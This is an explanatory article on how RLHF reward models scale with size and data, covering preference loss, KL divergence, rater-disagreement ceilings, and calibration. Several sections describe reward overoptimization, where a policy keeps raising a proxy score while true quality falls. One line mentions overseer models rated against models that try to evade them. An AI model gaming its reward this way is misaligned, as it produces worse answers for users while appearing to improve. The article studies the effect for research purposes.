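# How reward models scale compared with policies and world models

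## Reward models, policies and world models, and how scaling is measured

A reward model is a neural network that learns from recorded human choices to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who are slower and more expensive. They train a second network, the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Because the score only approximates what people want, a policy can raise its score without improving, and if training goes on long enough, it can get worse while the score still climbs.

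How soon that happens depends on the quality of the reward model and on how much the policy is optimized. Both change with scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in a network), the amount of training data and the computing power used. Researchers describe these changes with scaling laws, formulas fitted to training runs of increasing size.

### From preference pairs to a score

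A reward model is trained on pairs of outputs, each with a label marking the better one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed labelers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, asked which summary was better, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r.

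To get from two rewards to a prediction about a choice, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeler's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. If the scores were equal, each answer would have a probability of 50% and the loss would be 0.69 for either choice. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

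A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards it gives two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to both rewards changes no prediction, and the added constant can differ for every prompt. A raw score therefore has no natural zero, and scoring 3 on one question and 2 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

The formula also rests on assumptions that real preferences often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the reward difference matters, and it doesn't matter who the annotator is. If half the annotators always want the short answer and half always want the long one, the model can do no better than predict 50%, the same as if no annotator had a preference.

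Some developers prompt a language model, called a judge, to read both answers and write a verdict instead of giving a numerical score. The judge does the same job in the pipeline as a reward model.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing any weights. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights in small steps that make high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, in proportion to how much more probable the answer had become than it was under the starting policy. They did this to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

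Averaged over the policy's answers, the quantity they penalized is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), the usual measure of how far a policy has moved:

KL = average of ln[ P_new(answer) / P_start(answer) ], over answers drawn from the new policy

KL divergence is measured here in nats. If the starting policy gives two answers with equal probability and the new one gives the better answer 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats. Because the order matters, Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise.

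For best-of-n there is a shortcut that needs no probabilities at all:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, with n = 1,000 it gives 5.9, and reaching 10 takes about 60,000 samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The error is small when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is usually true of long free-form answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions.

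In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. They concluded that KL is a useful measure of optimization within one method but should not be used to compare two methods.

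### Proxy and gold

To find out when optimization turns harmful, an experimenter needs both the score being optimized and some measure of true quality. Human raters are the obvious source for that measure, but using them is expensive because estimating each preference probability takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve requires many points.

Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward, called the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold reward during the optimization, which required no further human labeling. Because reward scores have no natural zero, they shifted each model's scores so that the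 starting policy averaged 0. The resulting curves show overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has begun to fall.

The design makes measurement more precise but less realistic. The gold model always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contain none of the disagreement found among people. The proxy and gold models also share the GPT-3 architecture, so a flaw common to both would not show up as a gap between their scores. The set-up cleanly measures how a weaker model fails to track a stronger one of the same family, but it doesn't show whether the results carry over to human judgment.

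### One ancestor, and two senses of "world model"

Reward models and policies usually start from the same pretrained network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) built its reward model on the policy's language model because a reward model "needs to understand language". Stiennon and colleagues started both from the same supervised summarizer and kept them the same size. A better pretrained network therefore tends to improve both the policy and the reward model, but it is unclear whether it improves them equally.

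The common ancestor is itself a world model in a broad sense of the term. The narrower sense comes from reinforcement learning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a policy as mapping states to actions, and a world model as mapping a state and an action to the next state. For example, the team's models predict what a terminal will print after a command is typed into it.

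In the opinion paper *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues for a broader sense of "world model" that includes every language model. The state is the text so far, and the only possible action is to append one token, a word or piece of a word. Dubois grants that this is a degenerate case, because appending a token is trivial, all the content lies in choosing which one, and the same network is both simulator and agent. This makes measuring growth awkward, since the loss of a pretrained language model reflects both a world model and the starting point of a policy.

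### Free targets and bought labels

A world model's training data already contains the targets it must predict. In text, the target is the next token, and Dubois estimates the supply at about 10^13 tokens. Recorded interactions with an environment are much scarcer, around 10^9 samples by the same estimate, because somebody has to build and instrument the environment. These recordings still contain the next state, and nobody has to judge it.

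Each preference label records a judgment that someone has to make. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labeled sample costs about $1.30, based on the payroll of an earlier crowdwork project. Lambert's figure for 2026 is $1 or more per prompt, sometimes above $10. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, reports a lower price of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but its annotators labeled only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over roughly nine months. At $1.30 each, labeling as many samples as there are tokens in a 10-trillion-token text corpus would cost $13 trillion. A comparison isn't equivalent to a token, and nobody needs that many comparisons, but the calculation shows why preference training uses so much less data than pretraining.

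There are two ways around the price. A judge can supply the labels: Banerjee and colleagues produced synthetic pairs, answers included, for one to two cents. Or one can infer preferences from something people did for other reasons. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built some 15 million pairs out of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, by treating the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. (WorldPM is a reward model, in spite of the name.)

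Synthetic labels are cheap, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that they have little noise and more bias, while human preference data is noisy but has little bias. The difference matters for scaling because a larger dataset averages out noise but not bias. The noise in human labels is considerable. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. In Banerjee and colleagues' check, the two annotators agreed on 80% of 50 helpfulness comparisons and only 60% of 50 summary comparisons.

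### Accuracy, calibration and robustness

Accuracy is the share of labeled pairs on which the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each output. If a model is well calibrated, then among pairs where it gives one output a 73% chance of being preferred, people choose that output 73% of the time. Robustness is how accurate its rankings remain on outputs that a person has designed, or a policy has learned to produce, to score well without being good.

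Multiplying every reward by ten leaves a reward model's accuracy unchanged but raises a predicted preference probability of 73% to 99.995%. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that for optimization a reward model only needs to get the order right. This is strictly true for best-of-n, since the top answer stays on top. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the rewards also matters because they trade off against the penalty, so inflated rewards move the policy further from its starting point.

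### Power laws, logarithmic laws and ratings

A power law has the form y = a·x^b. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the starting value of x. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is a straight line with slope b. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts that the test loss of language models closely follows power laws, falling as parameters, data and compute increase over many orders of magnitude. The loss falls slowly when b is close to zero. With b = −0.1, halving the loss takes about a thousand times as much x.

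In a logarithmic law, y = a + b·log x, doubling x adds a fixed amount to y. Stiennon and colleagues reported that each doubling of the preference data raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8%. If these figures are percentage points, they describe a logarithmic law. The gains cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and in practice disagreement among labelers keeps the maximum below that.

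Ranking exponents from different studies by size is misleading, and so is ranking them within a single model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives the accuracy on a task that needs T correct tokens in a row as e^(−L·T), where L is the loss per token and none of that loss is irreducible. In one example, T is 20, the loss starts at 0.1, and it falls with compute at an exponent of −0.1.

| Compute | Loss per token | Accuracy | Exponent of accuracy at that point |
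|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.100 | 14% | 0.20 |
| 1,000× | 0.050 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.025 | 61% | 0.05 |

A power law fitted to the loss has the same exponent across the whole range, but one fitted to accuracy has an exponent that depends on which part of the range is used.

Accuracy on pairs adds a threshold, so a reward gap of 0.01 counts as a full success in the right direction and a full failure in the wrong one, though the loss barely differs. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) notes that this is why accuracy can look erratic while log-probabilities generally scale smoothly. In machine translation, the pretraining loss can even keep falling while measured translation quality gets worse, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

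Preference loss also has a high floor. If people choose A 73% of the time, a perfect reward model still averages a loss of 0.58 on that pair, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Reward models can only improve within that narrow range, and a curve fitted without allowing for the floor will have a misleadingly small exponent.

The Elo rating system, familiar from chess, is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, with a reward difference of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses Elo to rate models that act as overseers against models that try to evade them. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) points out that because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, a logarithmic law in Elo is a power law in strength. A power law fitted to Elo ratings themselves would be meaningless, because adding 1,000 points to every player's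 rating would change the exponent without changing any predicted result.

We therefore can't tell whether a reward model that gains 1.8 points of accuracy per doubling is improving faster than a policy that gains, say, 50 Elo points per doubling. Comparing them requires an outcome that depends on both, such as the highest gold reward a policy of one size can reach against a reward model of another.

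## How reward-model accuracy grows with size and data

Test accuracy is the easiest property of a reward model to measure because it requires only a fixed set of labelled pairs, not a policy. Some scaling studies instead report the loss on those pairs, which also depends on how confident the model is in each prediction.

### Early measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when reward models trained on comparisons outperform models trained to imitate good answers. They trained both kinds at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The imitation models trained on only the better output of each pair, and their choice in a new pair was the output to which they gave the higher probability per token. On three tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as ranking summaries, the reward models were well ahead,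 and their lead tended to grow with size. Part of the reason is that an imitation model must either discard all but the best examples or learn to copy mediocre ones. On six tasks with right and wrong answers, such as judging whether code passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally well.

The following year Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to the accuracy of reward models that had learned from crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful of two answers:

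accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P/10^11) + 0.015·log(D/80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point of accuracy and doubling the model size adds 0.5. Stiennon and colleagues had reported 1.1 points for data and 1.8 for model size, so the data estimates are close but the size estimates differ by more than a factor of three. By the newer estimates, raising accuracy by five points would take 28 times as many comparisons or about 1,300 times as many parameters.

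The formula covers only the helpfulness data. When Bai and colleagues trained the same networks on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, the learning curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fit them. They suggest that this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

Accuracy also fell when the test included only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and it fell further as the threshold rose. Good answers are harder to tell apart, rarer in the training data and closer together in score. Average accuracy over a whole test set therefore overstates how well a reward model can judge answers from a well-trained policy.

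### The ceiling set by disagreement

How far accuracy can rise depends on how much the raters disagree.

Suppose that for every pair in a test set, 75% of raters prefer one answer, and each label comes from a single rater picked at random. A model that always predicts the majority's choice will match the label 75% of the time. No model can do better, because which labels go against the majority depends only on the random choice of rater.

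If each label is instead the majority vote of three such raters, it matches the wider majority 84% of the time, so the ceiling rises to 84%. The ceiling is 90% with five raters and approaches 100% with a very large panel. There is no single ceiling for "human preferences" because it depends on the test set and how its makers collected the labels.

Two of these raters agree with each other only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), so a model without superhuman insight can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Bai and colleagues found something similar on about 320 comparisons. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed roughly 63% of the time, and the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

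Papers usually report the rate A at which two raters agree, which only narrows the ceiling on reward-model accuracy to a range. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling equals A. If every pair is equally contested, the ceiling is ½(1 + √(2A − 1)). All other cases fall in between, as long as the raters come from one population and judge independently. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites agreement of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions, so the ceilings are 76–86% and 73–84%, respectively.

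Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement rate implies an accuracy ceiling between 63% and 75%, and their formula gives 72% accuracy for a 100-billion-parameter model with 80,000 comparisons. That model may have been close to its ceiling. But it may have had more room to improve, because the ceiling depends on how often crowdworkers agree with each other, and that could be more than 63%.

A cleaner method is to collect several labels per item and split the raters into two groups. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels, computing the ceiling from one group's labels and scoring models against the other's. Under this procedure, a score that exceeds the ceiling by more than the margin of error is a warning that the ceiling estimate was too low, the test labels leaked, or the model and the ceiling were evaluated under different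 protocols. Preference datasets with one label per pair don't allow this check.

The lowest possible average loss also depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If labelers split 75 to 25 on every pair, it is 0.56. If they are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, it is 0.35, although the highest possible accuracy is still 75%.

Raters can also stop noticing improvement. Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers compare policies of different sizes. The Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but barely changed from 13 billion to 52 billion. They attributed the plateau to the raters, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

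### Fifteen million votes

WorldPM, by Wang and colleagues, is the largest study of how preference loss scales. "World" in the name refers to a unified representation of human preferences, not to world models.

To choose a source of votes, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model scored 84.4% when trained on StackExchange, 77.0% on Reddit and 69.0% on Quora. It scored 83.3% when trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board, so the subject of the questions mattered little.

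They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

| Tests | What separates the two answers | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | One contains a planted error, or is well written but off-topic or incomplete | Power-law fall | Power-law fall | Power-law fall |
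| Objective (6 sets) | One is correct: code, mathematics, knowledge, following instructions | No improvement on any set | Weak fall on two sets, rise on harder ones | Fall on all |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Users, trained annotators or GPT-4 preferred one | No fall | No fall | No fall, about level with 7B |

Wang and colleagues take the adversarial result to mean that many known weaknesses of reward models come from too little training data. That may be right for the tricks in these sets, but a fixed list of trick answers is easier to handle than a policy that keeps finding new ones. They conclude from the objective tests that the ability emerges only in larger models. The study can't locate the threshold, because it covers only three sizes, with a tenfold gap between the top two.

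The paper also reports a "moment of epiphany" in the 72-billion-parameter run. After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss dropped suddenly while the gradient spiked. The paper interprets this as the model discovering a more general representation of preferences, but one event in one run is weak evidence for that.

### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. Early in training, the model relies heavily on length. On held-out StackExchange pairs, it soon got 82% right where voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure held steady and the second rose. The correlation between the model's predictions and length fell as data and model size grew, though it stayed above the correlation between the votes and length. If the subjective raters reward long, heavily formatted answers,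 a model that comes to rely less on length will score lower with them even as it gets better at judging content.

To check this, they fitted a regression that predicts the test labels from the reward difference and four style features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. If style were the full explanation, the corrected loss would fall with scale like the others.

Style accounts for much of the missing effect of size but very little of the missing effect of data. After the correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model generally beats the 7-billion one, though it remains slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. More training data still brings no improvement, and the paper leaves open why. On HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled, the correction changes almost nothing, yet the curve is also flat.

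Noise in the votes is a second possible explanation, but a weak one, because losses on other tests fell in the same runs, with the same votes. Close votes were also no worse for training. Training on pairs one or two votes apart gave 63.1% accuracy on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers, compared with 62.5% for pairs at least 11 votes apart.

Wang and colleagues also argue that votes contradicting a reward model are better understood as genuine preferences than as errors. They selected pairs on which the voters' choices differed from an existing reward model's predictions and trained a new model on groups of those pairs. It scored about 38% on the Arena pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. This result can't distinguish preferences from errors, because selecting only the votes that contradict a good reward model produces a set of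 reversed labels even if every vote was a coin flip, and a model trained on those labels will score below 50%.

Disagreement among the test raters is a more plausible reason that WorldPM stopped improving, but its accuracy levelled off far below the limit that disagreement would set. Arena users apply no common standard, and some of their choices are plainly wrong. Wang and colleagues, for example, show one user preferring a false proof to a correct one. But if disagreement had stopped WorldPM, other reward models would have stopped at about the same accuracy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, two reward models with 8 billion parameters scored 70.6% and 77.3% on the Arena benchmark.

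The remaining explanation is that StackExchange voters and chatbot users have different preferences, beyond length and formatting. Accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs rose with both data and model size, so the model got better at predicting what StackExchange voters prefer, but not what the people in the subjective tests prefer.

In a best-of-n experiment, Wang and colleagues had versions of WorldPM trained on increasing amounts of data pick the best of 256 answers, then tested the picks on two benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers, the picks kept improving until 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, which asks only for the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model's picks were best after 0.6 million. Both benchmarks use language-model judges, so disagreement among human raters can't explain the difference, but their different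 instructions or questions might.

If the mismatch explanation is correct, a few labels from the right people should recover much of the value of the forum data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter models on 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, prior WorldPM training raised style-corrected accuracy on the Arena pairs from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons from another collection, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.9%. Askell and colleagues also found in 2021 that a first stage of training on forum pairs helped large models more with 500 task-specific pairs than with 5,000. Forum votes partly replace purpose-made labels, so they help less when those labels are plentiful.

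### Better labels or more labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team at Skywork AI pooled 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs using search engines and language models. Language-model judges then labelled similar pairs, with the human-checked examples in their prompts. The team trained a reward model on the result, found the pairs it got wrong and fetched more like them, and repeated this process for eight rounds. In the second stage, reward models and judges from the first stage were used to select which of the remaining pairs to keep, without human annotators.

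In tests on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million preference pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The labelling method mattered as much as the use of human annotators. Filtering by judges alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score. In a separate test of human annotation, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4, while labels from annotators who followed the full protocol, with detailed guidelines and outside tools, raised it to 74.2.

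Random label errors do limited damage to reward models because they don't change which answer most labels favor. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, a 90-to-10 preference looks like 70 to 30, and with enough data a model can still learn which answer is better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean training labels and still 75.7% when half of them were random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that accuracy withstood some label flipping.

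More data doesn't remove systematic errors. The simplest reading of the Skywork result is that public preference datasets contain many of them, such as biases shared by the language models that labelled the pairs.

The team also reversed the labels on the discarded pairs and put them back into training, which raised the average of its best 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6. The reversed labels are mostly the curating models' own judgments, so the gain shows that those models judged well. It provides little evidence about the people or programs that produced the original labels.

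*WildReward* (2026) trains reward models without annotators, using the feedback that users give in ordinary conversations with chatbots. These models match or beat conventional ones on several benchmarks, and the supply of such conversations grows with use. None of these studies gives a formula for accuracy that holds across data sources. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a formula for a different quantity, the gold reward that a policy can reach, as a function of the number of comparisons. The formula is based on the square root of a logarithm.

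### Returns to size

The Skywork reward models also allow a comparison across sizes with the same training data. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, has an easy version, in which style favours the better answer, and a hard version, in which style favours the worse one.

| Starting model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Arena preferences | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
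| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 90.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 93.0 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 91.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 91.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 91.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 97.0 | 86.5 |

In the Qwen3 series, the average score rises by 2.9 points per doubling of model size at first, then by 2.1, then by 1.5. On RM-Bench, accuracy improves most on the hard pairs, rising 15.3 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, compared with 1.6 points on the easy pairs. This fits WorldPM's finding that larger models rely less on style. Accuracy on Arena preferences also rises with each increase in size, so accuracy on subjective preferences can grow with size when the training data suit the test.

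The starting model matters at least as much as size. At 8 billion parameters and trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based reward model scores 6.5 points higher than the Qwen-based one. That is more than the Qwen series gains between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

*CodeScaler* (2026), which trains reward models for programming, shows a similar slowdown. Its models score 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Disagreement among raters probably does not explain the slowdown, because many of the benchmark's labels are based on planted errors or checked answers, and the Llama-based Skywork model scores 92.8 on the same benchmark.

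A shortage of suitable data is a more plausible explanation, and *SoliReward* (2025) reaches that conclusion for reward models that score generated video. Increasing the model's size to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by up to five points on videos unlike the training set, but only modestly on videos similar to it. A further increase to 14 billion added little, and on videos unlike the training set the gap between the scores of good and bad samples shrank, a possible sign of overfitting.

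### A scaling law for telling policies apart

If labels are the bottleneck, one option is to train reward models on a task that needs none. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a task, called policy discriminative learning (POLAR).

In the first stage, each training example consists of a prompt, two answers from one language model and a third from another. The network is given one of the first two answers as a reference and trained to score the other above the third, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between their scores. The label comes from the record of which model wrote each answer, so nobody has to judge the answers, and the data is as easy to produce as a world model's. A short second stage then uses answers that people have ranked, with the best one as the reference.

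Dou and colleagues trained five networks of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on the first task, using up to 54 billion tokens, and fitted two power laws to the validation loss:

L = 0.9·N^−0.0425 (R² = 0.9886)

L = 2.4·C^−0.0342 (R² = 0.9912)

N is the number of parameters and C is the training compute under the best allocation. R² is the share of the variation that the fit explains. Using ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 9%, and using ten times as much compute lowers it by 8%. Halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

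The high R² values support a power law less strongly than they seem to. The fitted loss falls by only 12% between the smallest and largest networks, and a logarithmic law would fit about as well over such a small range. The formulas also include no minimum loss, although some loss is unavoidable because two language models sometimes give answers that nobody could tell apart.

The loss measures how well the network recognises authorship. A network can learn to tell two language models apart by the opening phrases each uses most, without learning which model people prefer. It learns that in the second stage, which the two laws don't describe.

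Dou and colleagues also built full versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The first law, extended to those sizes, gives the larger one a loss about 6% lower, but the two performed about equally on human preferences. They beat the best competing reward model by 24.9 and 26.2 points on questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, for example. Versions that skipped the first stage were still competitive on preference tests. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model produced better policies than the smaller one, a difference that barely showed in the preference tests.

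## Calibration before and after optimization

Calibration, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the gap between two rewards. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer it 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, writes the condition this way:

P(A preferred | predicted probability = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

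A reward model can be accurate and still fail this test badly. The example below compares two invented reward models on the same 1,000 pairs. Model B's rewards are model A's multiplied by three.

| Pairs | People prefer the model's pick | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| 300 | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| 200 | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

Both models pick the same answer in every pair, so both have an accuracy of 70.5%, but only A is calibrated. The usual measure of the difference is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins of similar probability and averages the gaps:

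ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

For A this is zero. For B it is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 0.17, so B's predictions are off by 17 percentage points on average.

A model can also have a low ECE when its predictions are uninformative. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that predicts the dataset's average for every input has an ECE of zero. In the example, that model would give each pick a 70.5% chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes the three models. Lower is better, and the score is 0.194 for A, 0.208 for the constant predictor and 0.225 for B.

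### Size and data

Bai and colleagues checked calibration in 2022 because they were about to use the scores as rewards. Their models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that the responses they scored higher won more often than predicted. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to accuracy but not to calibration.

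The closest thing to a size sweep since then is *RewardUQ*, which covers reward models built on Qwen3 networks of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their ECE was typically below 0.10. However, the researchers had first discarded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so the results can't show how calibration changes with size without this filtering.

The paper also attributes the diminishing returns in its own ranking score to overconfidence in larger models. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it sounds, because the score penalizes confident errors, and even a well-calibrated model will make some of those if it is often confident. In the paper's calibration plots, which compare models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller model is the one that is slightly overconfident when it makes a firm prediction.

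There is no scaling law for the calibration of reward models. Apparently nobody has trained a series of reward models across sizes, or across amounts of preference data, and fitted a curve to their calibration error without first filtering on that error.

World models in the broad sense are ahead on calibration. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the randomness of a model's generated text with its loss on human text, and fits power laws relating the gap between them to model size across four model families. The exponents are roughly −0.1 for stories and −0.33 for programming contests, so ten times as many parameters would cut the gap by about 20% for stories and half for code.

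Training method can greatly affect a reward model's accuracy and calibration at a fixed size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three models with 32 billion parameters on RewardBench. The baseline has an accuracy of 69.6% and an ECE of 26.7%, while the best of the three reaches 90.9% and 5.2%. Probabilities can also be corrected after training. *WildReward* uses Platt scaling, which computes confidence as sigmoid(a × score gap + b) and fits only a and b. With half of a benchmark used for fitting, the ECE on the other half was 2.8%.

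Judges that state their confidence in words or numbers are much worse calibrated. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o had an ECE of 39% to 47%, depending on how the researchers extracted its confidence, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had 57% to 67%. Stated confidence clustered at 90–100%, but accuracy was far lower. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports lower ECEs on grading tasks, averaging 10% for GPT-OSS-120B and 15.7% for other large models, but most of the stated confidence was still above 80%.

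Larger models do tend to have lower errors of this kind. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) offers an unflattering explanation, though it tested models on answering questions rather than judging. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, while accuracy rose with size toward that range, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. If the same is true of judges, the gap will widen again whenever the material gets harder, and a stronger policy could make it harder.

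*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A judge's confidence can also be estimated from its internal activations instead of from the confidence it states. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) does this with a linear probe, a simple classifier, and gets better calibration with less than a tenth of the computation the alternatives need.

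### Hard labels

A hard label records only which answer won, while a soft label records the probability that an answer wins, such as 73%. Hard labels don't harm calibration if each comes from a randomly chosen person, because the minority's choices then appear at the right rate over many similar pairs. They do harm it if the label always goes to the answer most people prefer, because this removes the minority's choices from the data.

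In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the answer with the higher gold model score was always labeled the winner, however small the difference. With a difference of 0.1, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the better answer only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. Because the labels don't show such near-ties, a proxy that can tell which answer has the higher gold score can keep reducing its training loss by widening its own score gap. Its probabilities come to reflect how predictable the gold model's ranking is, rather than how strong the preference is.

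Majority votes have the same effect. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) measured it in image classification, using a version of ECE without bins. Training on majority votes gave an error of 0.082, compared with 0.019 for training on the full distribution of annotators' answers with either soft or hard labels. Judges that produce one fixed verdict per pair also discard disagreement, so the move to synthetic labels probably makes reward models worse at predicting how divided people are.

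Gao and colleagues recalibrated each proxy after training by multiplying its scores by the constant that minimized the loss on a validation set with soft labels from the gold model. If a proxy had learned gaps four times too wide, for example, the constant would be one quarter. They had also tried sampling the training labels from the gold model's probabilities, but the results were noisier.

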